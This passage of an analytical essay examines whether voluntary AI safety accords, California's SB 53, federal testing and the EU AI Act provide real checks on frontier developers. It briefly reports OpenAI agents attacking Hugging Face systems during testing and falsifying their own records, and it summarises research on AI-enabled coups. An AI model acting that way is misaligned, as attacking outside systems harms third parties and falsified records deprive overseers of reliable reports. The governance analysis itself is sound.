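The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord currently creates no legal duties, but according to its text, its measures may one day become law.

Banks have organised their controls in much this way for decades, and it is a sensible way for a board to find out what its staff are doing. But all the reports go to one board, whereas the American Constitution puts nobody in charge of all the branches of government. A president can't give orders to the Senate or dismiss a judge, but a chief executive can give orders to both the people who run the controls and the people who check them, and can usually replace the auditor.

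### The four layers and the six conditions

| | Internal controls | Internal team | Outside auditor | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate appointment | No | No | No, the company hires it | Partly, since shareholders elect directors |
| Secure pay | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Power to block | Only if managers agree | No | No | Yes, if the board supports it |
| Motive to use it | Mainly conscience | Mainly conscience | Reputation, against the wish for repeat work | Duty to the company and fear of scandal |
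| Knowledge | Best | Good | What the company shows it | What the others report |
| Final judge outside | None | None | None | None |

The outside auditor looks most like a constitutional check, but the accord contains very little detail about the role. Desai points out that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. The Gujarat experiment suggests that audits are likely to be unreliable when the client makes these choices and nobody re-checks the work.

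The board committee has more power, because a board can dismiss the chief executive. Its freedom to use that power depends on who elects the board. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported replacing him as chairman, but the proposal failed. Google's founders hold just over half the votes at its parent company, and Musk controls xAI. A director can be independent in the usual legal sense, with no job or large contract at the company, and still owe the seat to the person whose decisions the committee reviews.

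The accord also provides no final judge. If an auditor calls a fault serious and the company disagrees, the company decides. The nearest thing to an outside judge might be the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

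### The warnings at OpenAI

The accord faced an early test the same day, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside staff warnings about the cybersecurity of the company's models. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

People inside OpenAI had therefore noticed a problem, as an internal control should allow, but they could not make their managers act. The accord might have helped a little, because it has the staff who run the controls report to the board committee, so a warning can reach the committee even if the chief executive doesn't want to hear it. This is probably the accord's best feature, but it would work much better if staff could write to the committee directly, because a manager who edits their report can remove the warning.

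A committee alone would not have been enough. OpenAI already had a safety committee that could stop the release of a model, but the main model in the attack had not been released. The public learned of the warnings from the Times, which had seen the emails, and not through any of the accord's four layers.

### The case for the accord

Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Amodei, another signatory, used similar words. Zuckerberg also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles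 (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The administration's better argument is that AI is too complex for outsiders to understand easily. Trump said it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models," and Hadfield and Clark want private regulators for the same reason. Legislation is also slow. Six companies can revise a one-page promise in an afternoon, but the EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through because ChatGPT had appeared. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report on AI.

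A shared promise also helps outsiders. Journalists, investors and the companies' own staff can now ask whether each signatory has an independent board committee, and a company that has to say no will be embarrassed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered.

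Trump described the accord as "morally binding," which weakens the comparison with a constitution. A moral obligation restrains only people who care about keeping their word, so the accord relies on trustworthy actors where Hume would have looked for a safeguard against knaves. Newsweek's commentary called morality a poor way to regulate such a dangerous technology.

Huang said that the developers were "moving together as one". That is encouraging if they are moving towards higher standards, as reactor owners did after Three Mile Island. But Madison relied on officials having different interests, because a legislature and a president with the same interests have little reason to expose each other. If the six companies agreed on a weak standard at one of their regular meetings, none of them would gain much by pointing it out.

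The accord does little harm as an addition to the law but could do more harm as a substitute for it, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

### California's disclosure law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) exactly one year before the accord. The law has some enforcement power and has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year.

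Such a developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. It must follow its plan and may not make materially false statements about these risks. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any dangers it has assessed in models that only its own staff use. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

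Developers write their own plans under SB 53, so a cautious company takes on stricter duties than a careless one. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that the state does not approve the plan. The state also cannot forbid a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a developer before any harm occurred, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

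SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much this duty depends on the law's definitions. Most of the incidents the law covers involve injury, death or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt in the attack. OpenAI's duty to report probably depended on another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawyers could argue at length about whether agents that falsified their own records met that definition.

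*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One reason is that a developer can't easily publish a safety plan in California and keep it secret in Texas.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

The federal government once had more power to demand information than California does now. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers of very large models report their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

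Trump's order of 2 June 2026, by contrast, provides for classified tests of AI models and a clearing house for cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can choose whether to let the government test a model before release, and the order gives no official the power to delay a release after a bad result.

Government testers do have one advantage over METR or an audit firm, because they may know things about foreign weapons programmes or hackers that no private evaluator can find out. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* made this point, listing classified intelligence and secure computing among the things that "no private company can replicate". A voluntary test by people with that knowledge may well be more useful than a compulsory one by people without it, provided the developer takes part and listens.

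### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting the six conditions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, ask for access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

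A scientific panel of independent experts, who are not allowed to have ties to AI developers, also helps the Commission. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an investigation. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Developers do not choose the Commission or the panel's experts, and they do not control their pay.

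The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. If a quarter of that revenue came from Europe, a year's withdrawal from the European market would cost the developer $12.5 billion, more than eight times the maximum fine.

The weakest condition is motive. The Commission wants Europe to have advanced AI, and it would anger businesses, and probably the American government, if it ordered the withdrawal of a popular model. In November 2025 it proposed postponing some of the AI Act's other rules to make compliance easier for companies. The scientific panel has less to lose by raising an alarm, but it can't order a withdrawal.

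| | Who can compel disclosure? | Who can stop a release? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | The company's own board | None |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | None |
| California's SB 53 | The state, for plans, summaries and serious incidents | Nobody outside the company | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

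Even the Commission's power is poorly suited to the danger that OpenAI's agents revealed, because they attacked outside systems during testing, before there was anything to withdraw from the market. OpenAI itself decided to pause some of its training afterwards. To stop such an attack, a regulator would need to know what a developer is doing before release and have the power to halt it.

### When rivals gain by hurrying

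Madison's officials lost little by blocking one another, and a senator who stopped a bad bill might even become more popular. An AI developer that delays a model in order to check it may lose customers to a company that doesn't. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend an extra month on safety tests, and the first developer's profit, in billions of dollars, is as follows:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
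|---|---|---|
| First developer tests | 10 | 4 |
| First developer skips the tests | 14 | 8 |

A developer earns 4 more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If both skip, each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. An expected penalty above 4 for skipping would make both test, and both would be richer. A developer can therefore sincerely ask the government to regulate the whole industry while refusing to slow down alone. The accord sets out what the companies should do but does not impose the penalty.

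Regular meetings might partly replace a penalty, since companies that expect to deal with each other for years can punish one that cheats by cheating in turn. But they would have to find out which company had skipped the tests, and the accord does not clearly require anyone to publish the audits.

More openness could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can sacrifice safety for speed, where the chance of disaster depends on how careless the winner is. The danger grew when there were more teams, when they disliked each other more and, more surprisingly, when they knew more about each other's progress. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to take less care. The model is very simple, but it suggests that publishing a developer's safety measures is wiser than publishing how close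 it is to a breakthrough. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report on how fast the company was progressing.

### When the company cannot pay

A penalty also stops working when the possible damage is more than the company could pay for. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that letting victims sue works well when companies know more than the government about the risks they run, but that safety rules set in advance work better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Developers of powerful AI know far more than the government about their risks and could also cause more harm than they could pay for, so Shavell's reasoning supports both lawsuits and safety rules.

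Let *a* be the chance that a model causes a disaster, *D* the damage, and *W* what the company is worth. The public's expected loss is *aD*, but if *D* is larger than *W*, the company's expected loss is at most *aW*, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation Kornbluh gave for Anthropic, considers releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $15 billion. If the release would bring in $40 billion, a company that cared only about money would go ahead. No fine for the damage could change that decision, because the $15 billion figure already includes the loss of the company's entire value.

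Weaker companies are even harder to deter. A struggling developer worth $50 billion would expect to lose only $0.5 billion from the same release, and it may need a bold release to survive. Competition tends to produce such companies because some developer is always behind. In a constitution, by contrast, the most dangerous branch is usually the strongest, which is why Madison wanted to divide the legislature and strengthen the executive.

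Compensation would not always help, even if the company could pay it. Importers could seek refunds of an unlawful tariff, and voters can repeal a bad law, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied its published files, and compensation cannot revive people killed by an engineered disease.

The American Constitution also handles urgent, irreversible decisions poorly. A president can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress or the courts, because the Cold War governments that set up the system thought there would be no time to ask them. Americans therefore rely heavily on the character of the president and of the officers who receive the order. A developer's decision to release a model is rarely so urgent. Weeks of delay may be expensive, but they leave plenty of time for someone outside the company to say no.

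### People without a vote

AI companies have no equivalent of voters, whom Madison considered the primary control on government. Customers can leave, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers to a rogue AI agent may never have been a customer. Shareholders can vote, but founders control several of the companies, and shareholders who profit from a risky release may approve of it.

Citizens can elect a government that regulates the companies. But this makes oversight depend mostly on legislatures again, and the people affected may live in other countries. Australians and Kenyans can't vote in American elections, though they will have to live with the same models.

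### Staff, investors and competitors

Defenders of private checks can reply that this account leaves out people who already have reasons to expose a company. Staff may care about safety, or fear working for the firm that causes a disaster. Competitors want its customers. Some investors also profit directly from bad news. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply, so one who was first to find a hidden danger at a publicly traded developer could make a lot of money. Short sellers are therefore directly opposed monitors whom the company has no power to remove.

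Research on corporate fraud supports this reply. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed only 10%, and the SEC 7%. No single kind of monitor caught most of the frauds, so it seems wise to have many kinds.

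In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who exposed a fraud, that person lost their job, left under pressure or had to accept very different duties. Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. American law lets people who reveal fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, and these rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with only 14% elsewhere.

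SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report dangers internally. It doesn't offer a reward for reporting. California could add one, but it would have to guard against false accusations, and in most cases of AI hazards there would be no recovered money to share with the whistleblower.

Lawsuits give outsiders another way to examine AI companies. After the Hugging Face attack, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that the company broke a California law on unauthorised access to computers, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the case proceeds far enough, they may be able to demand internal documents that OpenAI's agreement with METR kept out of the investigation.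 Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which suggests that its lawyers take the possibility of such lawsuits seriously.

Competitors, short sellers and employees can reveal a danger more easily than they can stop it. A competitor gains when a rival's model looks unsafe but can't block the model's release. A short seller wants the share price to fall and may not care whether the company then fixes the fault. An AI company's own staff have knowledge and a motive to act, and they could refuse to work. OpenAI's employees showed how powerful that threat is in 2023, though they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than to stop an unsafe model.

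### A government that also needs checking

The other reply is that giving the government more power over AI would create a new danger. A government with early access to the best models could use them to spy on its critics or attack other countries, and could favour companies whose owners support it.

The secrecy of the federal testing scheme makes this worry harder to dismiss. On 9 September 2026 a group of AI policy advocates wrote to Trump about the "confidential process" that gave the government priority access to frontier models. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), urged him to release the framework for reviewing those models. Officials have good reason to keep some tests classified, since a list of the ways a model can help build a weapon is dangerous. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for testing, and publishing them would let people see whether officials treated every developer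 alike.

In February 2026, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the first courts to consider the dispute disagreed about whether to suspend the label while the case went on. The company had the power to refuse the government, a motive to do so and a way to challenge it in court, and none of the monitors in the accord has all three.

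Madison also expected the states and the federal government to control each other. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, presents as an achievement a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from varying state laws. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but ending the state laws without a strong federal law to replace them would remove most of the compulsory checks on frontier developers in the United States.

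This reply is a good argument for checking the government's power over AI, but a weak one for leaving companies unchecked. Both can be checked, as in the EU, where the Commission can act against a developer and the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission.

### Dividing power between several kinds of body

Several recent proposals would divide the oversight of AI among different institutions. Hassabis modeled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reports that the version the leading companies were discussing in September would test advanced models before release.

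FINRA meets more of Madison's conditions than the accord does. Almost every brokerage that sells shares to the public has to join and pay its fees, so a firm can't leave after a harsh inspection. FINRA can fine or expel its members. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal punishments to the SEC and then to a federal court. Even so, both FINRA and the SEC missed the enormous fraud of Bernard Madoff, who had once helped run FINRA's predecessor.

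An AI version of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, would find it harder to stay independent of its members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can offend any one of them without much risk. An AI body with six members would depend on each for a large part of its income and on the group for nearly all of its expertise. The government could reduce the members' influence by setting their fees in law and appointing most of the board.

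OpenAI's June blueprint would give the federal government more of the oversight. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes one part of it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Companies would then have one set of duties, and federal testers could use classified knowledge. But if the states could no longer go further than the national laws, Congress would be strengthening federal oversight by weakening oversight in all fifty states.

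*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the risk that a company's leader or a head of government could use AI to seize power. Would-be tyrants have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse to help. A leader with enough obedient AI systems might not need them. The report therefore proposes dividing control over AI systems, so that several people or institutions have to agree on how to use the most powerful ones, and training the systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. These measures address a weakness that Madison did not have to consider, because in his day only people could carry out a president's orders.

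In July 2026, Zuckerberg presented "personal superintelligence" for everyone as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Wide access would make it harder for one group to dominate, and it would also suit Meta, which would supply the AI. But giving everyone a powerful model mainly helps them act, whereas a separation of powers lets people stop one another. Wide access is therefore a poor defence if one person in a million wants to start an epidemic.

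On the same day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to move beyond human control. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition and that he wanted the government to have this option. The signatories were asking for public officials to have a power over their own employers that no American agency clearly has today.
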